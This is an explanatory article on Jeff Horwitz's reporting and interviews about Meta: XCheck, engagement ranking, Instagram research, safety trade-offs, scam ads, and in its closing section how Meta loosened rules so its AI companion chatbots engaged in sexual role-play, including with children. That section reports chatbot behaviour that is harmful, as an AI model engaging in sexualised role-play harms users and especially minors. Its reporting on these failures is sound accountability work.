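# Jeff Horwitz's interviews on Meta, platform harms and AI chatbots

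## Jeff Horwitz and his 2021 interviews on the Facebook Files

Jeff Horwitz is an investigative reporter who has covered Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, since 2019. The company was called Facebook until October 2021. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* lists American Banker, Legal Times and the Associated Press among his earlier employers. He covered politics before technology, and said in Marketplace's *Now we know some of what Facebook knows* (2021) that politics had more or less become a tech beat anyway.

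Horwitz led the Facebook Files, a 2021 series in The Wall Street Journal that drew on leaked internal documents. The series won a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award, according to the author note in his 2023 book *Broken Code*. In mid-2025 he moved to Reuters, where he has reported on Meta's chatbots and its income from scam advertising. He and Engen Tham, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai, won the 2026 Pulitzer Prize for beat reporting for that work. Aaron Sorkin's 2026 film *The Social Reckoning* is about the 2021 leak.

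Two internal company terms come up in nearly all his interviews. Engagement means whatever users do on a platform that the company can count, such as comments, shares, replies and time spent. Integrity work is the company's name for staff work on platform safety and content quality. Much of what Horwitz described in 2021 happened when integrity staff proposed something that would reduce engagement.

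### The leak and the series

The documents came from Frances Haugen. WBUR's *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen's quest to make the internet safer* (2023) describes her as a data engineer at Facebook from 2019 to 2021. Facebook had hired her to work on civic misinformation. Horwitz had approached her, and she contacted him on the day the company dissolved its Civic Integrity team. She chose him partly because she had read his reporting on India, where she thought Facebook had spent far too little on safety.

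Hendrix (2022), in *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect*, transcribed the pair's first public conversation about the leak, which took place in Miami. Haugen had moved to Puerto Rico before learning that Facebook did not let staff work from a US territory, and she had about a month left at the company. Horwitz flew out, and she spent her last weeks at Facebook searching well beyond her own job. She found, among other things, slides that Instagram's leaders had presented to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Horwitz said the Journal's standards did not allow him to tell her to do anything specific. He also told her, "I was pushing you", and she agreed that his questions had shown her what the public needed to know.

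Facebook's staff wrote the documents, but Haugen selected them with a reporter's questions in mind. The selection is very large, at tens of thousands of documents, but it isn't random. Haugen and Horwitz also didn't want quite the same thing from it. Haugen told him that the disclosures were about people dying in countries where Facebook is the internet, and not about teenage mental health, which dominated the American coverage. She had allowed the Journal to publish the documents in full, but it chose not to. She had also wanted outlets in other languages to have access from early on, and that October a wider group of news organisations got the files.

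The Journal's daily podcast, also called The Journal, turned the reporting into eight episodes, which Great Pods' *The Facebook Files Episode List from The Journal podcast* gives as:

1. The Whitelist
2. "We Make Body Image Issues Worse"
3. "This Shouldn't Happen on Facebook"
4. The Outrage Algorithm
5. The Push To Attract Younger Users
6. The Whistleblower
7. The AI Challenge
8. A New Enforcement Strategy

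Horwitz's colleagues presented some of the stories. For instance, Georgia Wells explains the Instagram research to listeners in The Wall Street Journal's *The Facebook Files, Part 2* (2021). Horwitz gave his own long account in a September 2021 public radio interview with Terry Gross, Fresh Air's *What Leaked Internal Documents Reveal About The Damage Facebook Has Caused*.

### Size, complexity and will

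Gross asked him whether Facebook lacked the will to fix its problems or had grown too big to control. Horwitz rejected size as the explanation. He said nearly 3 billion users were a lot to be in charge of, but a platform could serve that many people in a simpler and safer way. Facebook could not, however, keep every feature and maximise engagement without causing problems somewhere, he said. He blamed the company's complexity and, in some instances, a "lack of will and lack of interest".

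Horwitz had examples of both complexity and lack of will, but he came back to lack of will. A company that lacks the will knows of a fix and declines it, while one that has grown too complex may badly want to solve a problem and fail to see how its own product will get in the way.

Horwitz's best general evidence is that the fixes existed. In a talk on 1 November 2021, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Exploring the dark, puzzling inner workings of Facebook*, he said he was shocked to learn that many of the problems "seemed solvable". Facebook could remove the reshare button or limit how far a reshared post travelled, without extra staff or decisions about what to censor. The company's own research had found that slowing the fastest-spreading posts to the 85th percentile of speed brought a double-digit improvement on misinformation.

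Horwitz was less sure why Facebook held back. At Harvard he said many of these fixes would not have hurt the underlying business much, and that he was "still trying to figure out why". On Marketplace six weeks earlier, he had said the fixes tended to "work against the company's interests". Both can be true if a fix reduces the comments or daily users by which managers judge a team but barely affects revenue. A former Instagram researcher described the job in similar terms in *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021): "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses."

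### XCheck

XCheck, or cross-check, was an internal programme that shielded prominent accounts from normal enforcement of Facebook's rules. According to a passage of the Journal's article reproduced on Election Law Blog, Facebook first meant it as quality control, a second look at actions against well-known accounts. By 2021 some of those accounts were completely immune from enforcement. Others could post material that broke the rules and leave it up until an employee reviewed it, which often never happened.

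Horwitz said on NPR's *'The Wall Street Journal' Takes A Deep Dive Into The Facebook Files* that the programme covered about 5.8 million users. DIGIT reported that staff could list an account for being "newsworthy", "influential or popular" or "PR risky". Horwitz told Gross that the programme included politicians, athletes, journalists (probably including himself) and an internet-famous dog called Doug the Pug. All of them could make trouble for Facebook, and the company's stated internal aim was to avoid "PR fires". He thought Facebook feared public embarrassment more than the harm it might be causing.

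Horwitz's main example was the Brazilian footballer Neymar. In 2019 a woman accused Neymar of rape, and he responded by posting a video that showed her name and nude photographs she had sent him. Under Facebook's rules, staff should have removed the post immediately and deleted his account. An employee tried to take the video down, but XCheck covered Neymar, so it stayed up for 36 hours and drew 56 million views. Senior leaders then decided to let him keep his account.

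Horwitz also cited Facebook's own estimate that 16.4 billion views of rule-breaking content had occurred solely because of delays in removing VIPs' posts, so the company had measured the effect of those delays. That is an average of five or six views for each of its nearly 3 billion users. He gave neither the period nor the total number of views on the platform, so it is impossible to tell from this figure what share of views were of rule-breaking content.

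An internal review in 2019 had already condemned the programme. Dozens of teams were enrolling people, almost any employee could add a name, and no lawyer checked the lists. Scaling Laws' *Inside the Facebook Files*, the listing for a Lawfare podcast with Horwitz, quotes a line from the memos: "We are not actually doing what we say we do publicly." Horwitz said that nobody at Facebook disputed the findings, but that with the 2020 election coming, executives would not give up one of their main ways of avoiding criticism from powerful people.

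Facebook said the extra review let it make sure it had applied its policies correctly, a defence that The Desk (2021) reported in part. That is a fair reason for a second review, but it is hard to reconcile with accounts to which no policy applied. It also doesn't explain how Facebook treated its Oversight Board, the outside body it had set up with $130 million to review its decisions. When the board asked for data on XCheck while considering Donald Trump's suspension, Facebook replied that it had none, although Horwitz had seen internal dashboards full of it.

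### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", which favoured posts that drew comments, reactions and shares. Zuckerberg presented this as a sacrifice for users' well-being, since people would spend less time on Facebook but would spend it with friends and family instead of on passive viewing. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in training videos and memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

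Under the point system that Hagey and Horwitz described, a like earned one point. A reaction, such as a heart or an angry face, earned five, as did a reshare without text. A significant comment or a reshare with text earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. With invented numbers, and leaving out the multipliers, two posts might score like this:

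| | Holiday photo | Attack on a rival party |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point) | 200 | 40 |
| Reactions (5 points) | 10 | 30 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 4 | 25 |
| Reshares with text (30 points) | 0 | 10 |
| All interactions | 214 | 105 |
| **Points** | **370** | **1,240** |

The attack gets half as many interactions but more than three times the points. Horwitz said on Fresh Air that "there is nothing more engaging than a fight", and quarrels produce a lot of comments. The formula includes no reference to anger, but an insult in the comments could earn as many points as a congratulation.

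Reshares made the problem worse. One part of the algorithm, "downstream MSI", promoted a post if it predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

The people who wrote the posts then adapted. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook to complain that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Peretti was not a neutral witness, since BuzzFeed had traffic to lose, but political parties were telling Facebook much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Some European parties said they had also shifted their policy positions. These are the parties' own explanations, in a report that did not name them,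 and parties have an interest in blaming an algorithm for their tone.

Integrity staff proposed reducing the downstream boost, and Facebook did so for civic and health content in spring 2020, after early tests had shown that this helped limit false material. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg that April to extend the change. She wrote in a memo afterwards that he was open to testing but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Horwitz told Gross that the MSI change had succeeded in getting people to comment again, and that giving up growth metrics was "always a hard sell inside that company".

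Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone answered that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before social media existed. WNYC's *Facebook Whistleblower Senate Hearing Recap* in October 2021 quoted a post in which Zuckerberg called it "deeply illogical" to say that the company deliberately pushed angry content for profit. Neither reply fully addresses Horwitz's account, in which the anger was a by-product and Facebook noticed it but declined to give up growth to fix it.

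The Cato Institute raised a stronger objection to critics of the formula, pointing out that users chose "Love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "Angry", which was the least used emoji and later lost its weight altogether. This is evidence against the angry face as the cause, but much weaker evidence against comments and reshares with text, which the formula weighted six times as heavily as any emoji. In August 2021 Facebook began putting less weight on predicted comments and shares for political content, which amounts to conceding part of the critics' point.

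### Apple and human trafficking

The trade in domestic workers was Horwitz's clearest example of a problem Facebook lacked the will to fix. The company had identified large-scale trafficking in which people from the Philippines and Africa took jobs in Gulf states, lost their freedom on arrival and could be resold. Horwitz said on Fresh Air that until 2019 Facebook permitted such sales on its platform if they went through a brick-and-mortar business in a country that allowed them. It had a team of a few people working on trafficking worldwide.

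Then Apple threatened to remove Facebook and Instagram from its App Store. Within days Facebook was taking down trafficking content "all over the place". Horwitz said things went back to normal once the crisis had passed.

Facebook already knew most of what Apple told it, but Apple could also hurt the company's business. Until then, the harm had fallen on workers in countries that, by Horwitz's account, brought Facebook growth but not much money. Losing the App Store would have stopped all iPhone owners, including those in rich markets, from downloading the apps, and Apple could remove them without waiting for a court or a regulator.

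The speed of the response is good evidence that Facebook could have acted sooner, but weaker evidence that the problem was easy to solve. A purge of a few days doesn't show that Facebook could sustain enforcement. The trafficking returned, which could mean that the company lost interest or that it could not keep up the effort.

Some of the shortfall came from a lack of resources. Horwitz said Facebook had nobody who could understand most Arabic dialects, and no way to route posts to the staff who understood the others. He called this "direct neglect", not an accident. The Next Web's *Facebook wants you to believe its AI is working against hate speech* (2021) summarised a Journal report from that October, which found that Facebook's AI could not reliably recognise first-person videos of shootings, or racist rants. In 2019 Facebook was spending $104 million a year on reviewing suspected hate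 speech, and a manager proposed "cost controls", according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *New Internal Documents Contradict Facebook's Claims that AI Can Enforce Its Rules* (2021). Facebook told the Journal that the savings went into better algorithms.

In the case of covid vaccines, Facebook did have the will to act. Horwitz credited Zuckerberg with making the pandemic a personal priority and acting early. Yet by early 2021 a small and very active group was flooding the comments under posts from UNICEF and the World Health Organization with anti-vaccine messages. Facebook had built its product to generate comments but had put little effort into understanding them, so its own promotion of reliable information gave the campaigners an audience. The damage here came from complexity, and the case illustrates that half of Horwitz's claim better than anything in the XCheck story.

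### The Instagram research

The most widely repeated finding came from a 2019 slide: "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Horwitz repeated it almost word for word on Fresh Air, as a statement about teenage girls in general, but the slide summarised research on girls who already had body-image problems. Horwitz, Wells and Seetharaman included that restriction in their article, and Wells mentioned it on television in Amanpour and Company's *Is Instagram Toxic?* (2021).

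If, for example, 40 of every 100 teenage girls had such problems, the finding would apply to about 13 of the 100, but a Fresh Air listener would have assumed 33. The slide's own headline is misleading in the same way, which may be how the mistake got into his summary.

A second presentation, from March 2020, reported that 32% of teen girls said Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies. Among surveyed teenagers who said they had had suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States said these had started with Instagram. Facebook's researchers also thought Instagram was worse than its rivals for social comparison, because TikTok centres on performance and Snapchat's filters keep attention on the face, while Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyle.

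Almost all of this rests on what teenagers said about themselves. The 2019 work combined focus groups with an online survey of 2,500 teenagers in the United States and Britain, and the 2020 body-image study had fewer than two dozen participants. Such a survey records what users blame but cannot show whether they would have felt better without the app. Two of the researchers told Wells and colleagues that it was unclear whether some findings were causal, and the research found that most teenagers could manage the negative effects. Facebook objected that the work was not causal. At Harvard, Horwitz said that the company was "totally correct", but that the research was still the company's "best understanding of reality".

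That reply is about what Facebook said about Instagram's effects rather than the effects themselves, and the evidence for it is much better. In May 2021 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, Facebook sent six pages that left it out. The public statements were much more reassuring than the presentations to executives, whatever the true size of the effect.

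Horwitz's view that the problems were solvable looks weakest in the case of Instagram. In a trial called Project Daisy, Facebook hid the count of likes, which teenagers had said made them anxious, but their well-being did not measurably change. Executives still argued for releasing the feature because the press and parents would see it as a sign that Facebook cared, and in May 2021 Facebook made it optional. That motive was unflattering, but the failed trial supported Mosseri's remark that there was "no silver bullet".

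### Facebook's rebuttal and Horwitz's answer

Gross said on air that Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, had published a post accusing the Journal of "deliberate mischaracterizations" and of attributing "egregiously false motives" to the company's leaders and staff. Without arguing the details, Horwitz replied that Facebook could say what it liked, and that the more useful response was coming from former employees who had done the work in question. They were saying publicly that the articles were largely right and that the company had a history of disregarding the people it paid to do integrity work.

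Former staff can confirm what they found and what became of their proposals. They are less well placed to say what Zuckerberg was thinking, and people whose projects lost out may be ungenerous about the reasons. Horwitz's own view of the company's motives was milder than Clegg's complaint implies. He told his Harvard audience that Facebook was no "evil force" and that Zuckerberg was not simply trying to make more money. He described the company as "deeply partisan in favor of Facebook" and said it had built something hugely successful without thinking much about the consequences for anyone else. On NPR, he overstated his case against Facebook when he said it was "not denying any of this stuff". Facebook accepted that the documents were real but disputed what several of them proved.

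Horwitz consistently gave Facebook credit for studying its own effects. Mosseri had commissioned much of the Instagram research himself, and Horwitz told Marketplace that he knew of no other technology company that had studied its effects on society so thoroughly. The interviewer, Jed Kim, asked whether the scrutiny might discourage such research. Horwitz called that "a deeply depressing thought" and granted that it was a legitimate question. In November, when Latanya Sweeney asked him at Harvard whether employees could still feel comfortable raising concerns internally, he answered, "Probably not." He did not attribute that entirely to the leak. When Haugen said in Miami that some former colleagues might accuse her of ending a golden age of openness, Horwitz told her that they had been saying it was over before she took any documents.

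## The Broken Code interviews: growth targets against safety work

Horwitz published his book *Broken Code* in November 2023 and gave interviews about it into 2024. In his 2021 interviews, he had mostly talked about one scandal at a time. Haugen's documents had the employees' names on them, so for the book he could ask the people who had done the work how it had come about. His fullest account of what he learned is in Hendrix's *Broken Code* (2023), a Tech Policy Press podcast with the same title as the book. He and Hendrix discussed the book's description of integrity work as "in many respects, the story of losses".

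Horwitz attributed the losses to incentives. Facebook constantly tested changes to its products, and a product team would launch a change if the team's growth figure rose. A safety team had to show that its fix would barely reduce usage. Under these incentives, misinformation can increase without anyone at the company wanting it to. If a feature raises both comments and misinformation, but the company measures only comments, the feature launches. The fix is then rejected because it reduces comments. The 2018 ranking change fits this pattern well.

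*The Secret Side of Facebook*, Law & Liberty's review of the book, describes average daily use as the company's "North Star". Staff also treated usage as a sign of whether Facebook was good for people. Horwitz told Silverberg (2024), in *The Failures of Facebook*, that the assumption was that users "must like it if they're using it more". By that reasoning, a fix that lowered usage was bad for users as well as for Facebook, which may explain why well-meaning managers could keep rejecting fixes.

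### What 0.1% of daily use amounts to

In a 2024 talk reported by Harvard Magazine, Horwitz said that giving up 0.1% of daily active usage for, "say", a 30% reduction in misinformation was "dead on arrival". The figures were an illustration rather than the result of a particular test, but he added that the trade-off was "not theoretical" and that Facebook had repeatedly made such decisions. A blurb from his publisher, Penguin Random House, also puts the engagement lost to fixes in tenths of a percent, though it is hardly independent support.

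Facebook had about 1.5 billion daily users at the end of 2018 and 2.1 billion at the end of 2023, so 0.1% was between 1.5 and 2.1 million people. Usage would fall by the same percentage if nobody left but every daily user skipped one day in a thousand, or about one day every three years.

A manager could still have reasons to refuse a fix that lowered daily use by 0.1%. Safety teams had many ideas, and twenty such fixes would lower it by 2%, or some 40 million users at the 2023 figure. But twenty growth experiments may likewise add a lot of hate speech, even if each adds so little that it is easy to excuse.

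### What the growth teams did not measure

Until late 2019, Horwitz told Hendrix, Facebook had no functional checks on whether a growth experiment was increasing hate speech. The company was 15 years old by then, and Horwitz said the date "absolutely floored" him. The new checks relied on classifiers, automated systems that sort content into categories. Staff then discovered that six months of growth work had been undoing the integrity teams' improvements to the ranking of posts.

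This is better evidence of ignorance than of greed, because a company can't knowingly accept hate speech for the sake of growth if it isn't measuring the hate speech. Horwitz said he had a lot of sympathy for people who had not foreseen what their product would do. He was less forgiving of their failure to look, and thought the early faith that Facebook made people better had been an excuse for a "lack of curiosity" about how it worked.

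A data scientist on Facebook's team responsible for new friendships told colleagues that half of all friending activity came from people who sent more than 100 requests a day. Horwitz considered this obvious spam, since nobody makes friends at that rate. He said Facebook had been building its tools to encourage these users, because getting a few motivated people to do more is easier than changing what everyone else does.

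Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users send 3,000 requests a day, and ten of them send half of those, at 150 each. A team that has to raise the total by 10% needs 300 more requests. The growth figure rises by the same amount whether the team helps those ten people send 30 more each or persuades 300 ordinary users to each send one more, to someone they had not thought of.

The data scientist's colleagues asked for proof that this was a problem, and suggested that people in the developing world might have a different idea of friendship. Asking for proof was reasonable, but the team had apparently counted the friend requests as growth without any proof that they were friendly. Limits on heavy use were unpopular in other parts of the company too. The book describes one user who sent 400,000 invitations to QAnon conspiracy groups in six months, an average of one every 40 seconds.

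### Prevalence and Béjar's survey

When Meta reports on safety, it usually cites prevalence, the share of content views that go to rule-breaking content. Horwitz called this a logical measure for some purposes. Its main critic in the book is Arturo Béjar, who was a director of engineering at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned as a consultant in 2019.

The opening chapter, which appears in *An excerpt from Jeff Horwitz's Broken Code* (Rowe, 2023), explains why Béjar returned. His teenage daughter had reported a man's sexual comment on her Instagram account, and Instagram replied that the comment broke no rules. Some months into his new job, Béjar looked up the Facebook reporting system that his old team had built. It now required users to allege a precise violation. On the last screen, a bright blue default button marked "done" archived the complaint without sending it to a moderator.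 A team had redesigned the system six months earlier to reduce the number of completed reports. "We may have moved the needle too far," a manager admitted in a memo. The company later said it had been trying to improve the quality of reports, not stifle them.

Béjar then ran a survey called BEEF (Bad Emotional Experience Feedback), which asked users what had happened to them in the past week. Horwitz said one in eight users under 16 had received unwanted sexual advances in that time. The Record's *Meta whistleblower testimony adds fuel to push for online kids safety bill* gives the more exact figure of 13% of Instagram users under 16. Horwitz said Meta was meanwhile publishing statistics according to which sexual exploitation on its platform was too rare to measure.

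Both can be true, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey result is a share of people. If 1,000 teenagers each see 500 posts, comments and messages a day (another invented number), they see 3.5 million items in a week. If 130 of them each receive one unwanted advance that week, the survey result is 13%, but the advances make up about 0.004% of views. Meta's figure would be lower still, since by Horwitz's account prevalence didn't cover harassing direct messages. Prevalence also leaves out violations that the software fails to recognise, such as Horwitz's example of a banned insult with an asterisk in the middle.

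The comparison isn't entirely fair to Meta. Sexual exploitation is a narrower category than unwanted advances, which may come from a classmate and break no rule. The survey also depended on what teenagers remembered and how they understood the question. But parents want to know how likely their child is to be harassed in a given week, and prevalence doesn't measure that.

Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that AI found more than 95% of the hate speech Facebook took down. In *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, Barrett (2024) contrasts this with an internal estimate that Facebook acted on as little as 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the platform. At those rates, Facebook might have removed 40 out of 1,000 hateful posts, and AI might have found 38 of those 40.

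### Zuckerberg's decisions

"Everything flows from Mark," Horwitz told Silverberg. One of his examples in the book, which Barrett recounts, is Sparing Sharing, a 2017 fix that would have reduced the spread of content disproportionately popular with people who posted hundreds of times a day. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's chief Washington lobbyist, objected that it would hit conservative publishers and activists hardest. Zuckerberg listened to the pitch for ten minutes, told staff to cut the weighting by 80% and added, "don't bring me something like this again."

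In the autumn of 2019 the Civic Integrity team charted Facebook's readiness for foreseeable problems in the 2020 election. The results were so bad that the team had to add two extra shades of red to the chart. The following spring, staff were realising how bad Facebook groups could be, but Zuckerberg was more concerned about excessive enforcement, because someone had taken down a group he belonged to. Horwitz told Hendrix that Facebook eventually acted on the data and hurriedly tried to clean up groups before the vote.

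The most serious decision came as soon as the election had been called, when, Horwitz said, Zuckerberg ordered staff not to shut down or study groups that denied the result. Horwitz believed nobody had reported this before the book. Samidh Chakrabarti, the head of Civic Integrity, wrote to human resources about a conversation with Guy Rosen, who oversaw all integrity work. Rosen had told him that if Facebook monitored such activity, it would come under pressure to act, which it wanted to avoid.

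Chakrabarti's memo is good evidence of the reason Rosen gave. Horwitz paraphrased Zuckerberg's order and didn't tell Hendrix how he knew about it. The company also didn't remain uninformed for long. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* describes an internal report from 2021 on Facebook's failure to stop the "Stop the Steal" movement, which denied Trump's defeat. Its writers called election denial a "new territory" for which Facebook had few policies before election night, despite months of preparation for a disputed result. Facebook contested part of BuzzFeed's interpretation. The report is compatible with Horwitz's account, since staff could have written it after the order lapsed, but the 6 January riot had already happened by then.

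Horwitz told Hendrix that Zuckerberg "desperately does not want to control speech online" and finds the whole topic boring and depressing. Horwitz objects to people talking about Facebook as if it were the open internet. In *The ins and outs of reporting on Facebook* (Jamali, 2024), he recalled watching Zuckerberg's 2019 speech on free expression at Georgetown University. Tens of thousands of users commented during the broadcast, many of them heckling, but Facebook displayed only comments with words such as "love" and "congratulations". Horwitz concluded that he and others had paid too much attention to what Facebook removed and too little to what it amplified.

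He also conceded that carelessness had helped Facebook succeed. Social media was a land grab, he said, and a company that thought carefully about each new feature would not have become as dominant. If so, a more cautious Facebook might have lost to a reckless competitor, leaving users no safer. That is a decent excuse for the early years, but not for the later ones. Horwitz told Jamali that the company had been cutting back on safety while running a 40% operating margin.

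### Objections to the incentive account

In December 2023 Horwitz appeared on Lawfare's *Jeff Horwitz on Broken Code and Reporting on Facebook* with Matt Perault, a former Meta employee who directed a technology policy centre at the University of North Carolina. They debated how Meta operates and how far it is responsible for harms traced to its products.

Growth is a poor explanation for some of Zuckerberg's biggest decisions at Meta. Kaplan's objection to Sparing Sharing was political. Rosen looked away after the election to avoid pressure, and users were not going to leave Facebook because its researchers were studying a few groups. Horwitz's answer is that fear of a row was also an incentive. At Harvard he said that leaving up 100 bad posts by a public figure was much less painful for the company than removing one marginally acceptable post. Growth targets and fear of a row both favour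 doing nothing, but they need different remedies, since a better growth target would not have dealt with Kaplan's objection.

Nick Clegg defended Meta in an essay called "It Takes Two to Tango," arguing that people are responsible for their own feeds. Horwitz replied that the company's own research routinely found users asking for more reliable sources and firmer enforcement. Such surveys don't settle what users want, since people ask for serious news and then click on gossip, but neither does usage, at least when a few hyperactive accounts produce so much of it.

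The account may also be lopsided, since Meta spent heavily on safety after 2016, a period Horwitz called "blank check time". He linked the spending to a fall in a metric called "Cares About You", which suggests that Meta would pay for safety when its reputation was suffering. Barrett, who admired the book, thought it neglected Meta's outsourcing of most content review to lower-wage firms, which is meant to save money and has little to do with growth. Barrett also noted that Meta's spokespeople disputed Horwitz's characterisations.

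Some failures were plain mistakes. Between the election and 20 January 2021, Facebook let through 8 billion views of rule-breaking posts because a filter for viral content had broken and nobody had noticed. Horwitz connected even this to incentives. Employees had complained that the way to get ahead was to be an "arsonist fireman", who builds something that catches fire and then takes credit for putting it out. He may be right, but if accidents count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to see what would count against it. A better test is a case in which managers wrote down how much they were willing to give up for safety.

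### Scam advertising as a later test

Horwitz reported such a case for Reuters in 2025, in stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint. Late in 2024, he wrote, Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion. Staff separately estimated that users saw 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, every day. These ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

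The description of Horwitz's November interview on Question Everything's *How Meta Is Making Billions From Scam Advertising* (2025) attributes the $16 billion to the 15 billion daily ads, but the $16 billion also includes revenue from ads for things like illegal casinos and banned medical products. The high-risk ads earned Meta $7 billion a year, or about $1.30 per thousand, so the 15 billion must be the number of times users saw such ads, not the number of separate ads.

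Meta banned an advertiser only if its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged likely scammers below that threshold more to win ad auctions, which made scams less profitable but earned Meta more from each scam ad it sold. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said tests had shown fewer scam reports and slightly lower overall ad revenue.

In February 2025 a manager told the team that vetted suspicious advertisers not to take actions costing more than 0.15% of Meta's total revenue, or about $135 million for the half-year. This is the closest documented match to what Horwitz said at Harvard, though the limit applied to revenue instead of daily use. If scams and banned goods still brought in around 10% of revenue, the team could have given up only about 1.5% of that money. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta was also aiming for a much larger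 cut in the scam and banned-goods share, from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. The target and the limit are compatible if honest advertisers buy most of the ad space that scammers lose, because total revenue then falls by much less than the scam revenue removed.

China provides stronger evidence, because Meta gave up a fix that was working there. About 19% of Meta's advertising revenue in China came from scams and other banned content, until a special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Then, after what a document called "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share was back to 16%. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

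Meta was quicker to act when a government made inaction expensive. It estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and decided to do so only where the law required it. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's entire profits in Taiwan, and Meta complied, much as Facebook had when Apple threatened to remove its apps. In Meta's tests, verification cut scam ads by as much as 29%, but Meta also showed some of the blocked ads more often in other countries.

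Stone said the leaked documents gave "a selective view", and that the 10.1% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it included many legitimate ads. He declined to give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025. The drop in reports may mean there were fewer scams, but people also stop reporting when nothing happens. In 2023, safety staff estimated that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scammers' messages.

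Outside comparisons are difficult because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out, no platform publishes the prevalence of scams. The article suggests that Meta is doing worse than Google, which removed 415 million scam ads in 2024. The removal figure is weak evidence, because a company with more scams also has more to remove. Earlier reporting listed by Indicator is better evidence of the problem's scale. In one case, a San Diego marketing agency had placed over $50 million of scam ads on Facebook.

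In Japan, Meta worked on what staff called "prevalence perception". Staff identified the searches that people used to find scam ads in Meta's public Ad Library, ran them repeatedly and deleted ads that looked fraudulent. Stone said this was not misleading, since the ads also disappeared from Meta's platforms. But once Meta had cleaned up the results of the searches it expected regulators to run, those searches gave a poor sample of the remaining ads.

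The scam stories are better evidence for Horwitz's broader claim that safety work at Meta had to be cheap than for his account of growth figures, because scam ads earn money directly but probably put people off using the apps. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited the Reuters reporting in a suit against Meta in December 2025. In October 2026, Horwitz joined Ben Whitelaw on the Ctrl-Alt-Speech episode *Meta Had A Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams, Lotta Scams* to discuss another suit, which Rhode Island had brought over Meta's alleged tolerance of scam advertising. Kaplan's departure from the company was also on the agenda.

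## The Journal's May 2025 episode: how Meta loosened its chatbot rules

On 27 May 2025 Horwitz appeared on The Journal's daily podcast to explain how Meta's chatbots came to engage in sexual role-play with children. By then Meta was promoting AI companions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. An AI companion is a chatbot with a persona, which people build or use for friendship, emotional support or romance.

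Horwitz began his account with a 2023 hacker conference, where Meta's chatbot proved the safest and most boring in a contest. Zuckerberg was reportedly displeased and told senior product staff that he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and would not miss out again. Meta then exempted romantic role-play, in which a chatbot plays a romantic partner, from its ban on explicit content.

Horwitz was retelling his article from a month earlier, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025). He had also discussed it on 30 April in another podcast, The Wall Street Journal's *Meta's Race to Popularize AI-Powered 'Digital Companions' Is Raising Concern*. The article gives the same events in a different order. Meta created the exemption in the wake of the conference, and Zuckerberg didn't make the remark about Snapchat and TikTok until the autumn of 2024. If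 that order is right, the remark can't have caused the exemption, although a podcast listener would have assumed it did. The article is probably right, because Meta's safety staff were already arguing about romantic chatbots in January 2024.

### The evidence for each step

Most of the sequence rests on people whom the Journal did not name:

| Step | Date in the article | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot proves hard to provoke in a contest at the Defcon conference | 2023 | The article's own account of the contest |
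| Zuckerberg complains that the team is playing it too safe | After Defcon | Unnamed people, describing what product managers told staff |
| Meta exempts romantic role-play | After the complaint | Unnamed people familiar with the decision |
| Zuckerberg says he won't miss out again | Autumn 2024 | Unnamed employees familiar with his remarks |
| Meta bars registered teenagers from user-made chatbots | Late 2024 | Unnamed employees and documents from the time |

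Horwitz's explanation depends most on the complaint after Defcon, which has the weakest support. His sources described what managers had told their staff, and a manager who wants to relax a rule has good reason to say that the chief executive is impatient. The exemption is hardly in doubt, since Meta was still offering romantic role-play to adults when the article came out. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted adding safeguards.

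The article also suggests why Meta relaxed its rule on romance. Its product staff had tried to interest people in using chatbots to plan holidays, talk about sport and do history homework, but users mostly wanted companionship, often with romantic overtones. For a team under orders to make the bots more engaging, allowing romance was an obvious first step. Horwitz had described the same conflict between growth and safety in *Broken Code*.

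Staff warned that the exemption would give adults access to sexualised personas of children, and children access to bots willing to role-play sex with them. By late 2024 they had accepted that Zuckerberg would not give up romantic conversation altogether. They asked Meta to stop its bots from posing as minors and to keep under-18s away from any bot capable of sexual role-play. According to Horwitz's sources, Zuckerberg at first vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teenagers. After more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar accounts registered to teenagers from chatbots that other users had made. Meta AI, the company's own assistant, remained open to everyone aged 13 and over.

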